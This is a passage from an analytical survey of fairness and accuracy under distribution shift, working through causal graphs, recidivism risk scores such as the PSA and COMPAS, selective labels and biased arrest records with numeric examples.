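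Felekis and colleagues calculate an interval for the effect instead. The modeller must know the causal graph, which mechanisms differ between the two places, and how large the differences can be. Suppose the therapy raises blood oxygen by 2 units in both places. In the city, each unit adds 3 points to a recovery score, so the effect is 6 points. If a unit could add from 2.5 to 3.5 points in the region, the effect there is between 5 and 7 points. If the modeller also knows that oxygen cannot help more in the region than in the city, the interval narrows to between 5 and 6.

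For larger linear models, the method learns a single transformation that approximately converts the source model into the target model. It derives the intervals from the largest error this transformation could have. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when the allowed difference was as large as the real one.

The method would help a hospital that wants to know whether acting on a risk score, for example by giving a therapy, will work as well as it did elsewhere. It would not help the hospital certify the score, because it does not bound a predictor's error or the gap between groups.

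### Choosing among the guarantees

In the intensive-care example, the hospital could use robust training if the type of unit did not directly affect the length of stay and the heart units could supply records without outcomes. If the hospital cared only about demographic parity, it could measure the gap from the same records. Without any records from the heart units, it would have to rely on a limit on how much patients and treatments could differ. The table compares the methods.

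| Method | What the modeller must know | Necessary data | Guarantee for accuracy | Guarantee for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery estimator, Subbaswamy and colleagues | The causal graph and which mechanisms change | Labelled source records | The prediction formula is the same in every setting, but its error may vary | None, unless the predictions depend only on quantities that C does not affect |
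| Bounds on unfairness, Chen and colleagues | The kind of shift and its maximum size in each group | Labelled source records | None | An upper limit on the gap |
| Robust training, Rezaei and colleagues | That P(Y \| X, A) stays the same | Labelled source records, and target records with features and groups | The best worst-case loss, including the fairness penalty, given the source averages | No gap under the opponent's outcomes, though the true gap may differ |
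| Consistent range approximation, Zhu and colleagues | Which variables affect selection | Selected records, and population statistics if available | None | A range that contains the true gap |
| Interval certificates, Felekis and colleagues | The causal graph, which mechanisms change and by how much at most | Source data, including experiments | None for predictors, but an interval for the effect of a treatment | None |

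## Recidivism prediction moved from one jurisdiction to another

American courts use risk scores to help decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, and many jurisdictions use a score that someone else built. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Its developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and several large cities have adopted it.

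Singh and colleagues list predicting recidivism, or further offending, among the problems their feature search can handle. In their version, the jurisdictions differ only in racial mix. Whether the search finds a feature set depends on how one draws the link between race and age in the causal graph.

### Race, age and the two-headed arrow

Singh and colleagues took their causal graph from Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, and added the setting variable C:

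- C → A. The jurisdictions have different racial mixes.
- A → W → Y. Race affects prior convictions (W), which affect recidivism (Y).
- Z → Y. Age and gender (Z) affect recidivism.
- A ↔ Z. Race shares unobserved causes with age and gender.

The analysis below also includes direct arrows from race to recidivism and from age to prior convictions, but leaving them out would not change any of its conclusions.

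Every path from C starts with C → A, but using race as a feature does not block them all, because the two-headed arrow also points into A. On the path C → A ↔ Z, race is a collider, so among people of the same race, age can depend on the jurisdiction. If C → A were the only arrow into A, using race as a feature would block every path, as using age did in the flu example.

The accuracy assumption requires both A and Z. Without A, the path C → A → Y stays open. Including A but not Z blocks that path but opens C → A ↔ Z → Y. The fairness assumption rules out Z, because C and Z are dependent given A. No feature set satisfies both assumptions, so the algorithm returns no solution for this problem, which is one of those listed in the paper.

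Singh and colleagues write only that Z "can be confounded by race", so other causal graphs are possible. If race affected the age mix (A → Z), or if the two were unrelated, race would not be a collider, and all four feature sets that include it would pass. If the arrow ran from age to race (Z → A), for instance because younger generations are more diverse, race would again be a collider and no set would pass. Zhang and Bareinboim use the two-headed arrow. *COMPAS Analysis*, a later causal model of data on the COMPAS score, also treats age and sex as confounders.

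Race and age can also be correlated in the data without a common cause if both affect a person's chance of arrest and the data cover only arrested people (A → arrested ← Z). Conditioning on race blocks the path from C to age, so the four sets pass, provided that every jurisdiction selects people for arrest in the same way.

An invented example shows what can go wrong with a common cause. In each of two counties, half of the people come from recently settled families. Of these people, 80% are young, compared with 40% of the rest. The counties differ only in how group membership depends on when a family settled.

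| | County 1 | County 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recently settled people in group b | 60% | 30% |
| Share of other people in group b | 20% | 50% |
| Group b's share of the population | 40% | 40% |
| Young people in group a | 53% | 63% |
| Young people in group b | 70% | 55% |

In County 1, a rule that flags all young people flags group b 17 percentage points more often than group a. In County 2, it flags group b 8 points less often. Suppose that 60% of young people and 20% of older people reoffend, whatever their group. The rule then detects 88% of reoffenders in group b and 77% in group a in County 1, compared with 79% in group b and 84% in group a in County 2. The disparity reverses even though, in both counties, 60% of people are young, 40% are in group b, and the rule's overall error is 32%.

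County 2 could have predicted this reversal before seeing who reoffended. Recidivism depends on race, age and prior convictions in the same way in both counties, so County 2 could have combined County 1's reoffending rates with records of its own population. The search returns no solution because it is limited to guarantees that don't require such records.

The mechanism behind a disparity matters here, and Zhang and Bareinboim use an extreme case to argue that equalized odds cannot distinguish one mechanism from another. In their example, everyone in one racial group is young and has a prior conviction, and nobody in the other group is young or has a prior conviction. Three classifiers, one using race, one prior convictions and one age, therefore flag the same people and have the same gap in false positive rates, 100 percentage points. Zhang and Bareinboim propose splitting the gap into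 a direct part, an indirect part through prior convictions, and a spurious part through shared causes.

In a second jurisdiction where race and age were unrelated but everything else worked as before, the classifiers that use race or prior convictions would still flag everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The classifier that uses age would flag young people in both groups, and most of its gap between the groups would disappear.

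### Records, arrests and release decisions

Real jurisdictions differ in more than racial mix. Wang and colleagues mention prosecution practices, laws, social services and judges' views. To isolate the effect of each difference, we return to the causal graph in which the search succeeds, which has no unobserved cause of race, and add one change at a time.

**Prior records (C → W).** Prosecutors in one county may charge minor drug possession, while those in another dismiss it. People who behaved alike then have different numbers of prior convictions. Using W violates the fairness assumption because C affects W directly, but leaving W out violates the accuracy assumption because the path C → W → Y stays open.

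This argument holds only if a record itself affects recidivism, for example by making it harder to find work. If past behaviour led to both the record and later offences, and the record had no effect of its own, W would be a collider that the modeller could leave out, like temperature in the flu example. Race, age and gender would then pass both checks, but the predictor would lose the criminal history that most such scores depend on.

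**Re-arrest (C → Y).** Courts do not observe offences, so in practice Y is a new arrest, charge or conviction. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) argue in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that concentrating patrols in a few neighbourhoods affects both the number of prior arrests and the recorded rate of reoffending. If patrols differ between counties, C affects Y directly, and no choice of features can block that effect.

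A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant, so the data contain only released people. This is the selective labels problem. Release is a collider between the jurisdiction's policy and whatever else the judge considers, so restricting the data to released people opens the paths C → release ← W → Y and C → release ← Z → Y. Using age, gender and prior convictions as features blocks these paths but violates the fairness assumption, because each of these features depends on C among released people.

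Judges also see things that the records omit, such as a defendant's threats against a witness. If these also predict reoffending, no set satisfies the accuracy assumption either. Suppose that half of the defendants with a given record have made such threats, and that 60% of those and 20% of the others would reoffend. County 1 releases 20% of the defendants who made threats and 80% of the others, so 28% of its released defendants reoffend. County 2 releases everyone, and 40% reoffend. A score trained in County 1 underestimates the risk in County 2, although defendants in the two counties behave identically.

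The table lists which sets pass each check, with equalized odds as the definition of fairness.

| What differs between jurisdictions | Sets that pass for accuracy | Sets that pass for fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial mix; race has no unobserved cause | All four with A | All eight | All four with A |
| Racial mix; A ↔ Z | {A, Z} and {A, Z, W} | No features, {A} | None |
| Racial mix and prior records | {A, Z, W} | No features, {A} | None |
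| Racial mix and re-arrest | None | No features, {A} | None |
| Racial mix and release, based only on recorded features | {A, Z, W} | No features, {A} | None |
| Racial mix and release, based partly on unrecorded information | None | No features, {A} | None |

With demographic parity, more sets pass the fairness check in some rows, but the last column stays the same.

Some failures are more serious than others. Where {A, Z, W} passes for accuracy, a new jurisdiction can use records of its own defendants to estimate the error and disparities there, as in the example of the settled families. For release, the source county must also have released at least some defendants of every kind. In the other two failing rows, a jurisdiction needs outcome data of its own or a justified limit on how much the mechanisms can differ.

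Release decisions can also distort measured fairness directly. Suppose that 40% of each group would reoffend, and that in both groups a classifier flags 70% of those who would reoffend and 20% of those who wouldn't. It satisfies equalized odds among all defendants. Now suppose that judges detain half of the flagged defendants in group b and release everyone else. Among released members of group b, the classifier flagged 54% of those who reoffend and 11% of those who don't. An evaluator who sees only released defendants would find gaps of 16 and 9 percentage points between the groups, caused entirely by the judges' decisions.

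### Two counties with the same behaviour

Two hypothetical counties use the same classifier and differ only in how many offences lead to an arrest. In every group, 40% of people offend, and the classifier flags 70% of offenders and 20% of non-offenders. In the first county, police detect 50% of offenders in both groups. In the second, they detect 50% in group a and 75% in group b. Detection does not depend on whether the classifier flagged the person.

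| Per 1,000 people in a group | 50% detected | 75% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested and flagged | 140 | 210 |
| Arrested, not flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Not arrested, flagged | 260 | 190 |
| Not arrested, not flagged | 540 | 510 |
| True positive rate, measured against arrests | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate, measured against arrests | 32.5% | 27.1% |
| Share of flagged people later arrested | 35% | 52.5% |

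The true false positive rate is 20% throughout. The measured rate is higher because the people without an arrest include undetected offenders, whom the classifier flags more often than it flags the innocent. If p is the share of people who offend, d the share of offenders whom police detect, and t and f the classifier's rates of flagging offenders and others, then

measured false positive rate = [(1 − p)·f + p·(1 − d)·t] / (1 − p·d).

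At 50% detection, this is (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7)/0.8 = 0.325. At 75%, it is (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7)/0.7 = 0.271.

By this measure, the classifier satisfies equalized odds in the first county and has a gap of about 5 percentage points in the second. The gap seems to favour group b, which police watch more closely. Calibration gives the opposite impression. A 35% probability of arrest for flagged people would be right for everyone in the first county but too low for group b in the second.

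A developer who tried to correct group b's apparent advantage could do harm. Raising the group's measured false positive rate to 32.5% would require flagging about 38 more unarrested people for every 1,000 members. Of the 510 unarrested members the classifier has not flagged, 480 have committed no offence, so nearly all the new flags would fall on innocent people.

Detection may also depend on the score. If a flag leads to closer supervision, police may detect 75% of flagged reoffenders but only 50% of unflagged ones. The measured true positive rate then rises from 70% to 78%, and the measured false positive rate falls from 32.5% to 26%, even though the classifier's predictions and people's behaviour have not changed. A county that compares arrests before and after it adopts a score could mistake these changes for evidence that the score works well.

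### Models moved between Kentucky and Florida

Wang and colleagues tested models on data from Kentucky and from Broward County in Florida. They defined recidivism as a new charge that led to a conviction, so their outcome depends on prosecutors and courts as well as police. They predicted six kinds of crime over periods of six months and two years. To move a model from one place to the other, they used only the features found in both datasets.

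Models trained in one place generally predicted less well in the other. For predictions of any kind of crime within two years in Broward, the AUC of standard machine-learning models was 3.5% to 6.0% lower when they were trained on data from Kentucky instead of Broward. For predictions in Kentucky, training on Broward data instead of Kentucky data lowered the AUC of these models by 5.1% to 8.6%, and that of simpler, interpretable models by 4.6% to 12.0%.

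The larger drops in Kentucky may be partly due to Broward's smaller dataset, since a model trained on fewer records usually predicts less well anywhere. Dataset size does not explain the drops in Broward, where models from Kentucky had more training data and still did worse than local ones.

The clearest evidence that the two places differ is how recidivism varied with age. In Kentucky, the probability of recidivism peaked among people in their early to mid thirties and was always below 40%. In Broward, it peaked between ages 18 and 29 and exceeded 50% at some ages. RiskSLIM, a method that produces short scoring tables, also selected different features in the two places.

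| | One point for each |
|---|---|
| Broward | Aged 31 or under; at least four prior misdemeanour charges; a charge in the last three years |
| Kentucky | At least two prior arrests; at least three; at least five |

Both tables convert points into the same probabilities: about 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. A 25-year-old with no record has a 27% risk by the Broward table and 12% by the Kentucky table. The gap is far larger for a 45-year-old with five felony arrests, all more than three years ago, whose risk is 12% by the Broward table and 73% by the Kentucky table.

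We cannot tell from these differences which arrow from C is responsible. If older people in Kentucky had longer records than those in Broward, for example, the link between age and recidivism would differ even if recidivism depended on age and record in the same way in both places. The weighting test that Schrouff and colleagues applied to hospital data could help by comparing recidivism among people with similar characteristics. Any remaining difference could come from behaviour, policing, prosecution or unrecorded characteristics.

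AUC also understates the problem for courts that act on probabilities. It depends only on how a model ranks people, so doubling everyone's estimated odds would leave AUC unchanged. Since recidivism was more common in Broward, a model trained in Kentucky could rank people there fairly well and still underestimate their risk.

The transfer test did not cover fairness. Wang and colleagues assessed fairness only in Kentucky, because the groups in Broward became too small once they divided people by race or gender and by outcome. They used calibration and the AUC within each group, rather than comparing average scores among people with the same outcome, a criterion related to equalized odds. They argue that if one group has more prior offences on average, a score that uses prior offences will violate this criterion, and that whether this is unfair depends on whether the records are biased.

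### A national score in Kentucky

The same study gives a more favourable example of transfer. Kentucky introduced its own risk score in 2006 and replaced it with the PSA in 2013. Wang and colleagues compared the PSA's score for new criminal activity with two models they had trained in Kentucky: the RiskSLIM table and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the features. The table below shows the AUC for recidivism within two years.

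| Group | PSA | RiskSLIM | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.742 |
| White | 0.713 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| Other races | 0.653 | 0.620 | 0.696 |
| Women | 0.714 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Men | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.753 |

The PSA ranked people about as well as the simple local table, and the difference between Black and white defendants was 2 percentage points. Its raw scores meant roughly the same for Black and white defendants and for women and men, except at the highest values, which few people had. The boosting machine was better in every group, so Kentucky could have gained from a local model. Part of that gain may come from the outcome the study measured, since it followed people for two years and the PSA is meant for the period before trial.

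All three did worst for people of other races, who made up 2.5% of the sample. Using a local model therefore does not fix poor predictions for a group with few local records.

The PSA's developers had data from hundreds of jurisdictions, while the Broward models used data from one. A score based on data from many places may depend less on the practices of any one police force. But similar AUCs within groups do not establish equalized odds, and they would not reveal the kind of change in the two-county example.

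Release policy can also vary widely within a state. Wang and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that racial disparities in release seemed to grow when Kentucky used the PSA. Within a county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants, but the statewide disparity grew because judges in different counties applied the scores differently.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the release rate rises by 20 percentage points in some counties and by 5 in the rest. If 80% of white defendants but only 30% of Black defendants are in the counties with the larger increase, the statewide release rate rises by 17 points for white defendants and 9.5 for Black defendants. Wang and colleagues suggest that using the scores uniformly might have made the system fairer. Uneven use also affects any later test of the score, because the counties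 then observe outcomes for different kinds of defendants.

### What local validation can establish

Wang and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions should train models on their own data and update them. A less demanding option is to keep a shared score and test it locally. The California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019) requires pretrial services agencies to validate their scores at least every three years, using their own most recent data or, if they have none, data from a similar jurisdiction in California. The law also covers bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

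The exception for similar jurisdictions assumes that a predictor will transfer between them. Two counties may have the same size and racial mix but differ in how they police, charge and release people, and no choice of features can handle those differences. For this purpose, counties are similar if they have similar practices, even if their populations differ.

Validation is now common. The Judicial Council of California evaluated four pretrial scores in a diverse set of counties, and Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, evaluated the PSA in a single county. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had introduced the PSA. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* calls local validation "still essential" there because the districts serve different regions.

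Pooling data from several districts can create a disparity between groups that exists in none of the districts. Suppose that police detect 50% of offenders in one district and 75% in another, regardless of group. Within each district, the classifier from the two-county example then has the same measured false positive rate for both groups. But if 80% of group b and 20% of group a live in the second district, the measured rate across both districts is 31.5% for group a and 28.3% for group b. A statewide validation should therefore report results for each district as well as overall.

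The Californian evaluation covered October 2019 to December 2020. The governor declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, according to Sacramento County's *Pretrial Pilot Program* (2022), so about two thirds of the evaluation period fell during the pandemic. If policing and release returned to normal afterwards, the results may describe conditions that no longer exist. Some counties in the programme also switched scores, according to California Courts' *Pretrial Release*, so a simple comparison over time is harder to interpret.

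The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) made four general recommendations for mitigating bias, but added that "no two pilot counties face the same challenges". It left each county to develop its own strategy based on its validation results and circumstances.

Counties could make those results easier to compare by publishing release rates for each score and group. Large differences in these rates would suggest that the released defendants may not be comparable. Multnomah County, in Oregon, says one purpose of pretrial scores is to make release decisions more consistent. Consistency would also help evaluators, because unrecorded information would have less effect on who is released if judges followed the recorded features more closely. But if judges detained everyone with a high score, nobody could observe whether those defendants would have reoffended.

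Validators can also examine missed court dates, which courts record themselves, so this outcome does not depend on police detecting an offence. It may depend on whether a county sends reminders, and it too is observed only for released defendants. If a score predicts missed court dates equally well in two counties but has different false positive rates for re-arrest, differences in policing or charging are one possible explanation to investigate before adjusting the score.

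## COMPAS and police stops

The guarantees described so far concern recorded outcomes. If the records misstate what a court or police force wants to know, a predictor can keep its measured accuracy and fairness in every setting and still be wrong about people. Two much-studied datasets have this problem in different forms. The data from Broward County, Florida, show whom police arrested again, which can differ from who offended again. The New York data show who carried a weapon, but only among people whom police chose to stop.

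### The Broward County records

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk score from the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined whether it was biased against Black defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes the data the journalists compiled, which cover defendants who received a score in one county in 2013 or 2014. The sheriff's office supplied the scores and jail records, and the journalists matched defendants by name and date of birth to criminal records on the county clerk's website. For each defendant, the data give age, sex, race, criminal history and score, and whether police booked the person into jail for a new offence within two years.

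Scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated a medium or high rating as a prediction of reoffending. Chiappa and Isaac give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 52% | 39% |
| Medium or high rating | 58% | 33% |
| Medium or high rating, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
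| Low rating, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that the score harmed Black defendants, because those with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high rating. Equivant replied that a rating meant roughly the same in both groups. The figures support this too, since they imply that about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high rating had a new arrest.

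Both sides described the data correctly. This is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, and the different arrest rates explain most of it. Let p be a group's rate of new arrests, t the true positive rate, and v the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. Then

false positive rate = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If t and v were both 60% in each group, the false positive rate would still be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

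The data also contain clerical errors from matching records across several sources, and a more serious mistake that Matias Barenstein reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. If 40 of 100 people with full follow-up have a new arrest, as do 15 of 50 people with shorter follow-up, the correct two-year rate is 40%, but ProPublica's rule would give 55 out of 115, or 48%. This mistake inflates the arrest rate and the share of flagged people with a new arrest, but does not affect the false positive rate, which depends only on people without a new arrest.

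The data do not clearly show which defendants stayed in jail before trial, so researchers cannot easily correct for release decisions. According to Northpointe, the data also lack several of the risk factors that COMPAS uses.

### The case against the benchmark

Researchers often use these data to compare methods for making predictors fair. Fabris and colleagues found them in 81 of the 558 articles they surveyed, more than any other dataset except the Adult income data. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that records from pretrial risk assessment are poorly suited to this purpose.

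Their objections cover every kind of variable. A new arrest is a biased measure of offending. Officials often record a defendant's race from observation instead of asking, and racial categories are not stable. Past arrests and convictions may reflect racial bias, and researchers must also choose how to summarise them. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) adds, drawing on the same critique, that nobody can correct the measurements because there is no reliable record of the truth to compare them with. It still reports results on the COMPAS data so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one, a practice that helps keep benchmarks in use after researchers have recognised their faults.

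Bao and colleagues also object that a fair score need not lead to fair decisions, because judges decide how to use it. A study of sentencing in Virginia supports this. It found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026).

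These objections limit what researchers can conclude from a good result on this benchmark. When Rezaei and colleagues tested robust training on the COMPAS data, they could check whether it controlled a gap in recorded arrests after an artificial shift, but not whether it gave equal treatment to people who would offend. Bao and colleagues instead recommend well-designed simulations, in which researchers know the true outcomes. Fabris and colleagues suggest looking for data that suit the problem, though they credit the COMPAS data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness.

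### Unfair paths

Chiappa and Isaac argue that the dispute between ProPublica and Equivant used the wrong criteria. They describe unfairness in data as an unfair causal path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome or the features. In their university admissions example, women apply more often to certain departments, which affects their chance of admission. Someone might consider the path gender → department → admission fair if women choose freely, but unfair if social pressure steers them away from other departments or if the university admits fewer people to the departments women prefer.

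Their graph for the COMPAS data has two paths of concern from race to new arrests. One passes through the neighbourhood where a person lives and the other through prior arrests, and both reflect the concentrated patrols described earlier. If either path is unfair, neither equal error rates nor calibration is a suitable criterion, because a perfect predictor of new arrests would satisfy both while reproducing every effect of uneven policing. Chiappa and Isaac therefore consider the conflict between the two criteria irrelevant here.

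Their argument shows that the two criteria are insufficient, but not what should replace them. Demographic parity would be appropriate if every path from race to arrest were unfair. But if race also affected offending through a path that someone considered fair, demographic parity would remove that influence too. Chiappa and Isaac acknowledge that deciding which paths are fair requires ethical and social judgement, and that the data alone may not settle it.

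### Bounds on counterfactual fairness

As Silva's example of test scores showed, data may not determine how a prediction would change with a person's group, but they can still set limits. Suppose an experiment showed that 50% of defendants would receive a high score if they were Black and 30% would if they were white. Then between 20% and 50% of defendants would receive a high score only if they were Black. The figure is 20% if everyone who would receive a high score as a white person would also receive one as a Black person, and 50% if no one would receive a high score in both cases.

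Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimate such ranges for the COMPAS score. Their method works as follows:

1. An algorithm uses the independences in the data to narrow down the possible causal graphs.
2. The researchers rule out more graphs using background knowledge, for example that a criminal charge cannot affect a person's age.
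3. A sampling procedure draws many complete causal models that fit the data and a remaining graph, and calculates the fairness measure in each.
4. The result is the interval that contains the middle 95% of these values.

Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of values for each unobserved cause is enough for the third step, even though such a cause could take any number. For four yes-or-no variables linked by unobserved causes, as in their analysis of race, each such cause needs only 17 values.

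They simplified the data to yes-or-no variables, including whether a defendant was Black, was over 30, had more than two prior charges and had a score above 5. They then split differences in scores into direct, indirect and spurious parts, as Zhang and Bareinboim had proposed. The table gives the results in percentage points. The direct effect of age is the effect of changing from over 30 to under 30.

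| Effect on the chance of a score above 5 | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Race, spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 | 4.2 |
| Age, direct | 3.3 to 45.1 | 41.8 |
| Age, indirect | −11.1 to −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Age, spurious | −26.1 to 31.6 | 57.7 |
| Sex, indirect | −2.0 to 16.6 | 18.5 |
| Sex, spurious | −12.8 to 15.2 | 28.0 |

(The paper's text gives the width for the spurious effect of age as 41.7 points, which does not match the endpoints in its table.) These intervals may also be narrower than the full range the data allow. Where the data cannot distinguish between models, the middle 95% depends partly on the initial weight the sampler gives each model.

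The narrow interval for race is less informative than it looks. The graph has no arrow from race to prior charges, the current charge or the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The whole difference between the groups, 25.4 points in the data, must then be spurious, meaning that it comes from unobserved common causes. The interval contains this difference, and its width therefore reflects estimation error, not doubt about whether race affects the score.

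For the same reason, the finding that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race follows from the graph. Chiappa and Isaac's graph has an arrow from race to prior arrests, as does the example Rho and colleagues use to introduce their method. With that arrow, the indirect effect could be large. Rho and colleagues warn that another discovery algorithm might produce a different graph. They also argue that a spurious effect can be unfair if, for example, a score relies on information about where people live.

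### The estimate of 12% to 19%

In an August 2026 article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reach a very different conclusion, estimating that a Black person receives a COMPAS score 12% to 19% higher than an otherwise similar person who is not Black. They used three methods: weighting people so that Black defendants and others have similar characteristics, matching similar people, and repeatedly dividing the data into groups of similar people and comparing scores within each group.

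All three methods assume that adjusting for the recorded characteristics makes people comparable. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history and socioeconomic status. Their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status, legal and custody status, and the agency that made the assessment, but not prior arrests or income.

This omission could produce a gap even if COMPAS treated people with the same record alike. Suppose that 60% of people with long records and 20% of people with short records receive a high score, whatever their race. If 50% of Black defendants and 30% of others have long records, 40% of Black defendants and 32% of others receive a high score. An analysis that leaves out criminal history would attribute the 8-point difference to race.

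Controlling for criminal history would answer a different, not necessarily better, question. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a Black defendant with three arrests has on average offended less than a white defendant with three arrests. Giving both the same score would overstate the Black defendant's risk relative to the white defendant's. The estimate that doesn't control for criminal history includes this effect of policing, but also any real differences in past offending.

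Other features of the analysis make the estimate hard to interpret. The 60,789 observations are split equally between scores for general reoffending, violence and missed court dates, and the racial gap may differ between these scores. The list of variables also includes a recommended supervision level. If this level depends on the score, controlling for it would hide part of the gap.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also conclude that standard models amplify the bias in their training data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.7 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on it. But the scores, which ProPublica collected to audit COMPAS, are the tool's output, not its training data, so the two figures compare COMPAS with a model trained to imitate it.

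Some amplification is also typical when a model turns probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have high scores, a model that uses only group membership will predict a high score for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, even though its probabilities are correct.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly argue that although a fairness constraint may make a model less accurate at predicting arrests, courts care about offences, especially violent ones. If arrests overstate Black defendants' risk and the constraint corrects for no more than that overstatement, they argue, the constraint does not reduce public safety.

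They used records of new arrests to test two constraints. Under demographic parity, the model rated nearly everyone low risk, including 607 of the 621 Black people in the test and 614 of the 623 others. Of the 262 Black people with a new arrest, the original model identified 155 and the constrained model 12. Of the 179 others with a new arrest, the number fell from 55 to 8. This reading uses the definitions in the article's conclusion; an earlier passage defines "positive" the opposite way.

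The result for equalized odds supports the article's argument better. By its counts, accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black people and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others, although a separate table shows a larger drop for Black people. The share of people wrongly rated high risk fell from 27% to 8% among Black people and from 10% to 3% among others. But the model correctly rated 49% of Black people with a new arrest as high risk and only 28% of others with a new arrest, so it did not satisfy equalized odds.

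Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the opposing case, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise. More Black defendants have high scores partly because more have prior arrests, which predict reoffending. Equalising error rates generally requires a different cut-off for each group, so a court would release some people with a higher estimated risk than some of the people it detains. If the estimated risks are correct, a court that released 100 people with a 55% risk in place of 100 with a 45% risk should expect ten more people to reoffend.

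Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognise that arrest data are biased, and one of them, Sharad Goel, later studied this problem with Michael Zanger-Tishler and Julian Nyarko. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe it, that work considers two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend, because they reached the same record with fewer offences. Using neighbourhood as a feature would therefore improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of offending, so a search that ranks features by how well they predict arrests would wrongly select it.

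We can't tell from arrest records alone which side is right about COMPAS. Suppose that only 180 of the 621 Black people in the test would offend, or 29%, the same as the rate of new arrests among others. The model with demographic parity rated 14 of the 621 high risk, so it would be wrong about 27% to 31% of them, depending on who the offenders were. The original model rated 218 high risk and could be wrong about 6% to 64%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes.

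### Arrests compared with offences

Drug arrests allow the clearest comparisons, because surveys can ask people about their drug use. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite an analysis of the National Survey on Drug Use and Health in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. This implies about 2.9 times as many arrests per user among Black people as among everyone else. The ratio is approximate, since drug arrests include arrests for selling, some people use drugs more often than others, and people may not answer surveys honestly. They also cite a study by Ojmarrh Mitchell and Michael Caudy, which found that Black people were 235% more likely than white people to be arrested for drug offences at age 27, despite being less likely to commit them.

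Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger instead compared people who had committed an offence together. Because both partners took part in the same incident, differences in the kind of offence cannot explain why police arrested only one of them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite this work for the estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offence. Such a comparison can include only offences that came to somebody's attention.

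The evidence on violence is less direct. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that found no support for higher rates of violent crime among Black people after adjusting for neighbourhood crime, economic conditions and policing. But this adjustment compares people in similar circumstances, so it does not show whether the groups' overall rates of violence differ, and those overall rates affect a score's calibration and error rates. They also note that their 12% to 19% figure is similar to an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention. That gap concerns judges' decisions, so the similarity is weak evidence about bias in arrests.

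Fabris and colleagues point out that a predictor with equal true positive rates for arrests may be fair only as measured by arrest records. Suppose half of group b's offenders live in an area where police detect 80% of offences, and the rest live where police detect 20%. A predictor flags 90% of offenders in the first area, where people have longer records, and 50% in the second. It flags 70% of all offenders in group b, but 82% of those whom police arrest. If it also flags 70% of offenders in group a, and detection there is unrelated to whether the predictor flags someone, the rates for offenders are equal but the rates for arrested offenders differ by 12 points. A developer who closed that gap would make the predictor flag offenders in the two groups at different rates.

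### Who gets stopped in New York

A search for weapons or drugs gives a better record of the truth than an arrest, because the police either find something or they don't. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe how researchers use search results to test for discrimination. If searches of minorities succeed less often than searches of white people, police may be searching minorities on weaker evidence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of New York's stop-and-frisk policy in which stops of Black people succeeded 2.5% of the time and stops of white people 11%.

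Oneto and Chiappa warn against applying the same test to a predictor whose training data record only whom police searched. The predictor could match those decisions equally well in both groups and still reproduce the discrimination behind them. Using the result of each search as the outcome avoids this problem, but nobody knows what police would have found on people they did not stop.

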